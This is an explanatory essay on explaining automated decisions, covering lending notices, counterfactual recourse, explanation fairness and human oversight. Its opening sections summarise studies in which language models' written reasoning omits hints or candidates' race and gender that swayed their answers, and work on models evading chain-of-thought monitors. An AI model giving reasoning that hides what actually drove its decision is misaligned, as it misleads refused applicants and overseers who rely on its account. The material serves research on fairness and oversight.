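An employer can also give a language model a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. The model will write out its reasons without a separate explanation method. Many current models write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer. That text can affect the answer, because the model produces the answer partly from it. But a detail in the résumé can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

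Researchers at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

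In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models' hiring decisions by varying the apparent race and gender of candidates with otherwise identical résumés. When they added realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not indicate that race or gender had influenced the decisions. A rejected candidate given that reasoning as an explanation would have read a plausible account of his qualifications, without learning that his name had affected the outcome.

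*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning is more reliable when a model can't reach the answer without it. If a model needs a long calculation to work out someone's debts, the steps will probably be in the text. But a model can react to a name without any intermediate steps, so discrimination based on names is among the influences that written reasoning is most likely to omit.

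An employer can check whether an applicant's name influences a model's decisions by changing the name, rerunning the model many times and comparing the results, much as a lender can rerun its scoring model. This method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest what to test. Their program altered applications to test each suggestion and flagged any feature that changed the decisions significantly but did not appear as a justification in the reasoning. They ran it on six models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found effects of race and gender that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and some effects that nobody had been looking for, including whether an applicant spoke Spanish and how formally the application was written.

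## Whether explanations help the person who was refused

Lawmakers want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs the facts the lender had on file and the standard it applied to them. To get a loan next time, she needs to know how large a change would be enough and what has to stay the same. An American notice that lists "length of employment" and "income" helps her begin to understand the refusal, but it gives her very little of the information she needs to contest it or to get a loan next time.

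### Do people understand the explanations?

Asking people whether they understand a decision system is an unreliable way to measure their understanding. For *Information That Matters* (2024), researchers asked 24 people how well they understood an automated decision system, before and after explaining it to them. Only four said beforehand that they didn't understand it well, and one said so afterwards. That person's confidence had dropped: "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." This participant may well have learned more than some of those who said they understood the system.

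The evidence is mixed on whether counterfactual explanations are the easiest kind to follow. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications with help from an AI system, and counterfactuals appeared to make the information on the screen harder to understand. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they were hard to understand because the rules came without any reasoning. The participants were playing the loan officer, so an applicant might react differently.

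In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who discussed what the GDPR requires also disagreed about whether counterfactual explanations are easy to understand. But they agreed that a company should explain what a counterfactual explanation is and how it chose the one it sent.

People seem to prefer explanations that tell them what to do over counterfactuals. Participants in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) rated such instructions as more actionable, partly because they were clearer. In the credit example, participants imagined being loan applicants. But they rated the advice without having to follow it, and even a clear instruction may not lead to a loan.

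None of these four studies followed refused applicants after a real notice to see whether they understood it, challenged it or successfully reapplied. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) called for research on what people do with explanations and suggested starting with records of how earlier applicants eventually won approval.

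### Finding something to dispute

An explanation helps someone challenge a decision if it points to something that could be wrong. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, gives a hiring example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An employer that says it considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the employer says its records show four months of relevant experience and it requires twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

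Counterfactuals can also help applicants find errors in their data, if they show the figures the lender used. One participant in *The explanation dialogues* valued them because consumers could check that the company had entered their data correctly. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes the notice required in American lending as part of a wider framework of rights for people who were refused because of inaccurate data.

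However, advice that helps someone reapply can hide an error. Suppose a lender refuses a woman mainly because of a bankruptcy that belongs to another person with the same name. The lender tells her to save $2,000 more, the smallest change that would reverse the decision. She might save the money, get the loan and never discover the error, which could later keep her from renting an apartment. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know which factors counted most against her, including those she can't change, while a person who wants a different result needs to know which are easiest to change.

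US credit rules don't let lenders choose only the second kind. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a lender that uses credit scoring may not leave out any principal reason. To help with both errors and reapplying, a lender would have to give two kinds of information.

### What a loan letter takes for granted

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of income and ten points for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 80 points. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in her job for two and a half years gets 75. The lender can truthfully tell her that she needed another $5,000 of income or another six months in the job. Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to show how much a lender assumes in saying this.

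It assumes that she can change one input and leave the others alone. But she has to do something to raise her income, such as changing jobs. If a competitor hires her at $60,000, she gets twice the increase the letter mentioned, but her time in the job goes back to zero and her score falls to 60. If she stays and gets a $2,500 raise in three months, half the increase the letter mentioned, her score reaches exactly 80. An applicant whose letter mentioned only income wouldn't know that changing jobs could hurt her.

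The letter also depends on the lender knowing which change is smaller. Developers usually compare inputs by how much they vary in the training data, which doesn't reflect how hard either change would be for this applicant. She may need to leave her job for one with better health insurance, which would make advice to stay useless to her. The lender could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but she would have to give up her privacy to get it.

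Advice can also go out of date. If a recession leads the lender to raise its threshold to 85, the applicant who waits six months will have her 80 points and still be refused. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this use of counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. Under this rule, an applicant who made the change would get the loan even if the model had changed in the meantime. This would make the advice much more valuable, but the lender would have to make some loans that it now expected to lose money on. An expiry date, such as one year, would limit those losses.

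The lender decides which route to approval to disclose, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. Raising her income might qualify her for a loan at 25 percent interest, while paying down her debts might qualify her for one at 9 percent. If the letter mentions only income, she may never learn that she could have qualified for the cheaper loan.

Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several counterfactuals so that people could choose among them, and some companies let consumers test changes in an online simulator. But someone could reconstruct the model from enough answers, so lenders have a reason to limit how many they give. Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and exploring a legal duty to give advice in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Disclosing the method would cost lenders little, though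 a regulator could probably do more with it than an applicant could.

### When no change would be enough

Sometimes an explanation can't tell a person how to reverse a refusal, because nothing she can change would be enough. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), Ustun, Spangher and Liu studied models that add up weighted inputs. If people can raise and lower at least one input that affects the score without limit, everyone has some way to reverse a refusal. But real inputs have limits, and one that nobody can change may decide the outcome. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of three good answers, subtracts 1.5 for a past bankruptcy, and requires three points for approval. Someone with a past bankruptcy can get at most 1.5 points, so she will be refused whatever she does about the three answers. A notice that listed one of them would lead her to work on something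 that couldn't reverse the refusal.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often this happens. For each input *j*, they looked at all the changes a person could make to it and calculated the share that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = P\big(f(x+a) = 1 \mid a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) = 1 means that the model approves an applicant with inputs *x*, and *A*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) is the set of possible changes to input *j*, including their side effects. For example, adding a year to an applicant's credit history also adds a year to her age. In one illustration, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved if she reduced her loans to two or to none, but not to one. Her score for the number of loans is therefore two-thirds. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so its score is 1, and she can't change her age.

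The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets and generated notices listing the four factors that SHAP or LIME ranked highest for each refused applicant. The table gives their results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

| | Home equity credit lines | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible change is enough | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
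| Changing one input can be enough | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Only changing several inputs is enough | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| SHAP notice lists an input that can be enough by itself | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| LIME notice lists an input that can be enough by itself | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |

In the home equity data, 77 percent of the SHAP notices listed no input that could reverse the decision by itself. The explanation method is only partly responsible, since 59 percent of the applicants had no such input. The notices listed one for slightly more than half of the other 41 percent. In the German data, they listed none for any applicant. Leaving out inputs that people can't change raised the share of notices listing an input that could reverse the decision alone from zero to 34.9 percent in the German data, but only from 23 to 29.7 percent in the home equity data.

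The type of model also made a large difference. On the home equity data, boosted decision trees left 53.1 percent of refused applicants with no way to win approval, compared with 22.2 percent for logistic regression. A lender could measure this share before choosing a model, just as it can compare models' approval rates across groups.

Even a useful factor can mislead if the notice doesn't say how to change it. In another test, with boosted trees, one applicant was using 99 percent of her available credit. She would have been approved if she had cut this to 66 percent, refused at 55 percent, and approved again below about 50 percent. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7 percent of the notices listed even one factor for which any change past some threshold, in the direction most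 people would expect, would reverse the decision.

Barocas and colleagues had considered it unrealistic for a lender to use a model that rewarded lower income. Lenders can prevent this by requiring that the score never fall as income rises, and many probably would, so this part of the study may exaggerate the problem. The figures in the table are probably too optimistic, though, because they exclude only changes that are impossible for everyone. An income that nobody would offer a particular applicant still counts as reachable.

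Cheon and colleagues propose listing only inputs that can reverse the decision by themselves. People who can't change the result would get no explanation, and the lender would alert its developers or a regulator instead. This would spare people false hope, but it couldn't replace the American notice, which must give the principal reasons whether or not anyone can act on them. Someone refused because of a bankruptcy recorded by mistake would not be told the reason, which she would need to get the record corrected. The scores would be valuable as an addition to the notice, particularly if the lender had to say plainly when no change would currently be enough.

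### Testing the tools that lenders buy

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, tested software that companies sell to lenders. The researchers built four models from American credit bureau records covering 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression with more than forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). The researchers then picked 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10 percent and treated them as refused.

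Five companies and four open-source tools named four factors behind each refusal. To check these, the researchers looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on those four factors. If the factors drove the refusal, the model should have refused the matching applicants too. On the two complex models, only 4 percent of matching applicants passed when the factors came from the best group of tools, which used SHAP to rank inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk. Tools based on LIME did little better than chance, with 28 percent of matching applicants passing, compared with 33 percent when the researchers chose four factors at random.

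The best tools therefore found factors that were closely related to the refusals. Yet when the researchers improved those four factors and ran the complex models again, an average of only 13 percent of applicants passed. A model with hundreds of inputs gives little weight to any four of them, and many applicants started far from the threshold.

The researchers also asked six companies for a realistic path to approval within a year, preferably with no more than four changes. The table shows the averages for the tools that attempted each model.

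| Model | Changes per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted decision trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool could get 98 percent of applicants approved by the boosted trees, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. The paths to approval also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. Typically, only one of the four factors behind a refusal (two for logistic regression) appeared in the same company's path, and for roughly a third of applicants none did. Two companies' paths for the same person usually had nothing in common.

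A list of 137 changes doesn't require 137 separate actions. Paying off one credit card can change dozens of inputs, because a credit file describes the same debt in many ways. The researchers think advice about groups of related inputs could give people a plausible path to approval. They acknowledge that their simulation could be wrong in either direction. It misses improvements that would come automatically with a suggested change, and it misses harm, for instance if someone pays off a card by taking out a personal loan.

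Blattner and colleagues warn against treating these results as an argument for simple models, since a simple model may leave out some of the ways people improve their credit. That is a fair point, but an applicant has to satisfy the lender's model, and the tools found a way to do that much more often when the model was simple. The study didn't cover the letters applicants receive. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so no one could translate the factors into the phrases that consumers read.

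### Saying how far the advice holds

Explanation cards, which state the limits of an explanation alongside it, answer some of these objections. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* includes a card for an applicant in a set of German credit records. A decision tree refused her because she has no savings, and the card recommends opening a savings account and building it up to 100 Deutsche marks. According to the card, this will work as long as her savings stay above 100 marks and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans don't affect the result, but a new job or another dependent might. The card also states that the model refuses similar applicants under the age of 26.5 for the same reason, and that they would get the same advice.

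The warning about the checking account is the most useful part of the card. Someone opening a savings account could easily open a checking account at the same bank, and she wouldn't learn from an ordinary counterfactual that this could make the bank refuse her the loan. A card can also show that advice is useless in practice, for example if it holds only for savings between 100 and 105 marks. The card doesn't protect her if the bank replaces the model, so she would still need something like the promise that Wachter and her colleagues proposed.

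The example is easy because a person can read a small decision tree directly. With hundreds of inputs, the card might have to list many more exceptions, or the advice might hold only for people almost identical to the applicant. The researchers who designed the cards left the question of whether people interpret them correctly to later studies. They cite work by VanNostrand and colleagues (2024) suggesting that people find counterfactuals easier to understand as ranges than as single points. This is encouraging, but a card also contains warnings and exceptions that readers may skip.

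### Challenges, corrections and human review

Lawmakers could focus less on explaining the model and more on giving people a fair chance to get a decision changed. In a comment, Thornhill asks Colorado to require companies to give specific reasons for a decision early enough for people to challenge it, and to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. Reviewers would need the authority to change the result, and companies would have to record what the human decision-maker considered at the time. Thornhill also distinguishes correcting a false record from disputing what a company inferred from a true one.

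That distinction shows why a right to correct data isn't enough. If the lender thinks an applicant has been in her job for six months when she has been there for six years, a correction may solve the problem. But if the lender concluded from an accurate record of her job changes that she was unreliable, she has nothing to correct. She needs someone who can consider why she changed jobs, which the model may have been unable to do.

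A reviewer also needs an explanation, because it is hard to judge an objection without knowing what drove the score. These rights therefore affect what an explanation should contain more than whether one is needed. The recorded value and the standard it failed to meet would help a reviewer more than a ranking of inputs would. A lender could also produce them more easily for a scorecard than for a network with hundreds of inputs. An applicant with an accurate record and no special circumstances would gain little from a review but would still need to know what to change.

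The comment is a proposal and gives no figures on how often such challenges succeed. Lenders could collect these figures fairly easily. A lender could randomly send some refused applicants its usual notice and others a notice that also shows the recorded values, the standards and a way to reach a reviewer, then compare how many in each group found errors, got the decision reversed or qualified within a year.

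## Whether explanations expose discrimination or improve human oversight

The Senate committee behind the 1976 credit law expected that lenders who had to state their reasons would be less likely to discriminate. An explanation can protect people this way only if the discrimination shows in the reasons for individual decisions and the explanation reports those reasons accurately. Someone who reads the explanation must also recognize the problem and be able to act on it, even if the reason is a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait.

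*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorted statements about explanations and fairness from 175 articles into seven claims, including that explanations help people measure unfairness, trace its source, reduce it and judge it for themselves. Many of the articles didn't specify what kind of fairness they meant or who would benefit, and some treated explanation as enough to guarantee fairness. Deck and colleagues reply that a person can understand a model completely and still find it unfair, and that an auditor can compare groups' results without any explanation.

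### Reasonable letters, unequal results

The example lender refused 220 applicants in group A and 340 in group B. Suppose it sends each of them a letter that truthfully gives one main reason for the refusal.

| Reason in the letter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income too low | 80 | 85 |
| Debts too high | 90 | 95 |
| Too little time in current job | 50 | 160 |
| Total refused | 220 | 340 |

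The lender refuses 5 percent of group A and 16 percent of group B for too little time in the job. That criterion accounts for 11 of the 12 percentage points between the groups' approval rates, but only someone who sorts the refusal letters by group can see this. An applicant in group B who started her job eight months ago would probably find the reason in her letter plausible, and so would a lawyer who read it. The other 559 letters would look just as ordinary if read one at a time.

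An investigator can use the count to identify which criterion to examine, which the approval rates alone don't show. The count doesn't prove that the lender broke the law, because time in the job might predict repayment well and a less discriminatory alternative might not exist. The letters are useful evidence once someone has all of them and knows each applicant's group. An applicant has only her own letter, and the lender often doesn't know applicants' groups.

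Some developers look for discrimination by checking how much weight a model gives to the protected trait. A low weight doesn't guarantee demographic parity, although Deck and colleagues found articles that assumed it did. The example lender's model could produce its whole 12-point gap without ever receiving an applicant's group. A high weight doesn't prove that approval rates differ either, because when base rates differ, a model may need the trait to approve both groups at the same rate.

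Group statistics can also miss unfair treatment that a letter would reveal. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a model's results can satisfy every standard fairness criterion while its reasoning is unfair. Suppose a lender takes ten points from graduates of women's colleges and gives ten points to people in a mostly female occupation. Men and women might end up with equal approval rates, but a women's college graduate in some other occupation has lost ten points for no good reason, which an accurate letter would show her.

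Explanations may be inaccurate, since different methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) report in *SoK*, a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, that a company can produce fair-looking explanations for an unfair model, and that an explanation of a fair model can wrongly suggest that the model relies on a protected trait. An investigator who trusted such explanations could miss discrimination or allege it where there was none.

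### Do people recognize a proxy?

Even an accurate explanation helps only if someone notices the problem it reveals. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 people recruited online. They took real records of small loans and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that in the altered records men repaid on time more often than women. They trained models that marked down either women or graduates of women's colleges. Participants used a model's predictions to judge whether applicants would repay on time. They saw either the applicant's gender or the applicant's university. Some also saw a chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the applicant's score.

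Each participant first judged ten applicants. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, a ratio of 0.67. Participants who saw the chart were more likely to recognize that the model was unfair when gender was one of the inputs, but the chart made no significant difference when the input was the university. A women's college is a fairly obvious proxy for gender, and most people would have more trouble noticing that time in a job was a proxy for race.

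Noticing the bias didn't lead participants to correct it. Those who saw the chart accepted fewer women than those who didn't, whether the chart showed gender or the university. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalize the model's predictions instead of questioning them.

The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Participants without charts who were told both were more likely to call the university-based model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. Participants with charts accepted more women after the disclosures. So the charts began to help once people also had a comparison between groups, which a letter to one applicant doesn't contain.

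It's debatable whether accepting more women was the right response in this experiment. The researchers had altered the records so that women were less likely to repay on time, and participants who followed the model were therefore more accurate when judged against those records. A real loan officer wouldn't know whether a recorded difference like this was genuine or came from past discrimination.

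*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence about people who read explanations. Its surveys showed 818 people recommendations from a loan model that favored men, with explanations drawn in various styles. People whose explanations stated the size and direction of each input's effect understood the model much better than people who had to infer them, scoring about 39 versus 23 on the researchers' scale. Clearer explanations also made people more likely to perceive bias and less likely to trust the model. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer, so people were responding partly to how it behaved.

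But they had an easier task than most readers of explanations. The applicant's sex was one of only five inputs, and the survey included a man and a woman who were identical in every other respect and got different recommendations. The clearer design also had only a small effect on detecting bias, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Kaufman and colleagues could also make people perceive less bias in the same model by changing the design, and trust then went up. A company that designs its own explanations could do the same.

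Perceiving more bias isn't enough to detect discrimination reliably, since someone who suspects every model will catch all the biased ones but also accuse all the fair ones. Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun tested reliability directly in *Discrimination Exposed?* (2025) and found that explanations failed to help people detect discrimination. According to Ustun (2025), this was true even when the researchers trained the participants and controlled their beliefs. That is a serious problem for laws that rely on ordinary recipients to spot discrimination, because recipients get no training and have varied beliefs about lenders and employers.

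### Reviewers who see the reasons

Lawmakers also expect explanations to help the people who supervise and can override automated systems. Explanations can reduce discrimination this way only if supervisors override wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations improve human oversight of AI recommendations. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Six recommendations were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. The AI system labeled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten,"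 and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she." The two sets of highlighted words came from different models that made the same 14 recommendations.

The explanations didn't improve accuracy. Participants were right 59.5 percent of the time without an explanation, 56.9 percent with the job-related words and 58.0 percent with the gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57.1 percent of the time.

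The explanations did change which mistakes people made. Participants who saw gendered words rated the system's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw job-related words. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it. The extra overrides were no more accurate than the others. Without explanations, participants had mistaken women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. This gap grew with job-related words but fell to 9.7 points with gendered words, because participants mistook fewer women and more men for teachers.

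The gendered explanations therefore helped by a fairness metric. But participants were no better at recognizing who was a professor, only more willing to contradict a stereotype, whether or not the stereotype was right in that case. This might be acceptable if the only goal is to equalize error rates, but it does little for a man who is misclassified because a reviewer distrusted a correct recommendation. The job-related words are more worrying because they made a system with the same errors look fairer, and people relied on it in a way that increased the disparity.

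*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem among clinicians, who know their task better than laypeople do. The study gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. Some then received predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favored pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Adding an image that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model reduced the loss to 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The images often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't treat this as a reason to reject the model's prediction.

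Explanations may also add little when the AI performs well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and an explanation. Only the gain from the prediction was statistically significant.

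Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two in decision tasks. It did better than both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it. Explanations made no significant difference. Adding a person and an explanation to an automated decision therefore doesn't by itself improve it, though a particular explanation could still help with a particular task, since the average covers many kinds of both.

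### Advice from language models

The experiments in that analysis predate mid-2023, and few of them involved language models, which can generate fluent arguments for a recommendation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of explanation with 308 people who answered questions with a language model's help. When the model's answer came with an explanation, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the answer came with sources or if the explanation contradicted itself.

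Hiring managers can also adopt an AI system's bias when the system gives no explanation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Participants with no AI recommendations or unbiased ones chose candidates of different races at about the same rates. When the system favored one race, participants chose the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time. The experiment didn't test explanations, but it shows how much influence an explanation would have to counteract. An employer that relies on a manager's review as a safeguard should test whether the manager's choices differ from the system's.

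Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians were randomly assigned to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman with chest pain. They proposed a treatment plan, then could revise it after seeing advice from GPT-4, a language model that is now far out of date. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for the white man and from 63 to 80 percent for the Black woman, a similar gain in both groups. The trial shows that doctors will take good advice from a language model without treating these two patients more unequally, but it doesn't show whether they would reject biased advice, because the researchers hadn't made the advice biased.

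### When an explanation makes checking easy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer, which would explain these mixed results. Describing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. Anyone can check an AI's route through a maze by following the line to see whether it hits a wall. But a chart showing that an applicant's occupation lowered her score by 0.04 doesn't let a loan officer check whether she will repay.

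*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. The benefit disappeared when checking took about as much effort with the explanation as without it. People were choosing sensibly where to put their effort, so telling them to be more careful might not help much.

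Some reasons for refusing people are easy to check in this way. If a hiring system reports that a candidate has no nursing license, a reviewer can look for the license in her application. If it reports that she lacks leadership potential, the reviewer has to evaluate her from scratch or accept the claim. Employers could therefore ask for explanations that cite particular lines in an application. These would help reviewers catch factual errors, including errors that affect one group more than another. They wouldn't help with the letters about time in the current job, because the facts in those letters are correct and the criterion itself may be the problem.

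### Explanations as a developer's tool

Developers are much better able than applicants or reviewers to find and correct discrimination, because they can examine thousands of explanations, test what they suspect and change the model.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model they had deliberately trained badly to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. In the training pictures, the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. The researchers showed some of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME had highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students did well partly because anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf, whereas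 a credit model's faulty input may be a number that looks normal.

A readable model can reveal a subtler fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more intensively, but a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed care. Doctors could see the rule and recognize the mistake. Average accuracy on past records wouldn't have exposed it, because the rule made those predictions more accurate.

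*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested explanations that highlight the words that influenced a hate speech detector's predictions. These explanations were effective at identifying individual biased predictions, and developers could use them during training to reduce bias. But they weren't a reliable way to pick the fairest of several models, so developers who want to do that have to measure each model's results across groups.

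When a developer finds a suspicious input, removing it can backfire. Deck and colleagues give the example of admissions tests. Some students can afford coaching and several attempts, so the same score may reflect different abilities in different groups. A model that can't take the group into account may misjudge the students who had only one attempt. Group information also matters for detecting hate speech, because the abusive words depend on whom they target. Deleting every input associated with a group could leave a system that works mainly for the largest group.

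The remedy also depends on where the disparity comes from. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, distinguish biases that originate in the automated system from those that mirror inequality in society. Suppose the example lender finds that time in the current job causes most of its gap. If its data record seasonal workers as having a new job every year, and a larger share of group B does seasonal work, the lender can correct the records. If employers lay off members of group B first, the records are accurate, and correcting the model won't stop the layoffs. The lender can still look for another criterion that predicts repayment equally well.

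Developers can sometimes reduce a model's bias by changing its internal computations instead of its inputs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the racial and gender gaps they had found in language models' hiring decisions. Telling the models not to discriminate wasn't enough once the instructions also included realistic details about the company. The researchers then examined the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a résumé. They found the directions in which these numbers differed by race and gender, and set every candidate to the same neutral value along those directions. The gaps in interview rates, which had been as large as 12 percent, usually fell below 1 percent and never exceeded 2.5 percent. Performance on other tasks was largely unchanged.

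This method applies the same adjustment to every résumé, so the employer doesn't need to know a candidate's race or use a separate cutoff for each group. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an employer that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The researchers also had to know which traits to look for, and they compared interview rates between groups to confirm that the adjustment worked.

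## When a demand for explanation works against fairness

A developer who has to explain decisions will often choose a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard with few inputs. A simpler model ignores information about applicants, some of which might have shown that a person from a disadvantaged group was a good risk. It can therefore be less fair, though people tend to expect it to be fairer because anyone can inspect it.

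### How pooling hurts good applicants

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants and can make 1,500 loans. The applicants' chances of repaying depend on their credit record and income, and those with the same record and income repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit record | 900 | 600 | 75% |
| No record, steady income | 20 | 200 | 85% |
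| No record, no steady income | 80 | 200 | 45% |

The lender accepts every applicant who has a credit record and rejects the rest, so it can explain any refusal in one sentence. Group B gets 600 loans, or 40 percent of the total, and 75 percent of borrowers repay. The rule excludes 220 steady earners who would repay more often than the people the lender accepts, and 200 of them are in group B. The rule still looks reasonable because the applicants without a record also include 280 risky ones, who bring the group's average repayment rate down to 62.6 percent.

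If the lender accepts the steady earners first and draws lots among the record holders for the other 1,280 loans, group B can expect 712 loans, or 47.5 percent. The repayment rate rises to 76.5 percent. Group B's approval rate goes from 67 to 90 percent of group A's, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule. The new lending rule doesn't use applicants' group membership, and it takes only one more sentence to explain. But it is hard to discover, because a lender that has always refused people without a record has no data on how they repay.

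### The simplicity theorem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that under certain conditions every simple rule has a similar flaw. They judge a rule by the average value of the people it accepts, such as their repayment rate, and by the disadvantaged group's share of those people. With group B as the disadvantaged group, their conditions are:

- **Group adds nothing.** Two people with the same inputs *x* have the same value *f*(*x*), whatever their group.
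- **Disadvantage at every level.** Every combination of inputs occurs in both groups, but the ratio of group A to group B is higher for better combinations.
- **No coincidences.** Different sets of applicants don't happen to have exactly the same average value.
- **A simple rule.** The rule sorts people into cells. Each cell fixes some inputs and leaves the rest open, as a decision tree does, and everyone in a cell gets its true average as a score. At least one cell pools people of different value.

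In symbols, where μ is the share of the population with given inputs and a given group, the disadvantage condition is:

$$\text{if } f(x) > f(x'), \quad \text{then} \quad \frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,B)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',B)}$$

For any such rule, another does at least as well on both measures no matter how many people the decision-maker accepts, and strictly better on both for at least one number of acceptances.

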